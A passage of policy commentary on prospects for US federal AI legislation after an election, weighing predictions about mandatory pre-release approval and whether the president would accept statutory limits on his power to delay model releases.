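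Writing on election night, Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a law with tough standards and mandatory approval in the first few months of 2027, and thinks the election defeat makes Trump more likely to sign it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, more cautiously suggests that the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump has changed course on AI before, when the Mythos model alarmed his officials, and the text he signed with the companies in September says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

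The president may object less to testing than to who controls it. The White House can already delay a model through a private request or an export order, without publishing its criteria or defending them in court. Most of the bills would give the Commerce Secretary a firmer legal power to stop a release, but they would also set conditions on its use. The president may be more willing to sign that power into law than the conditions.
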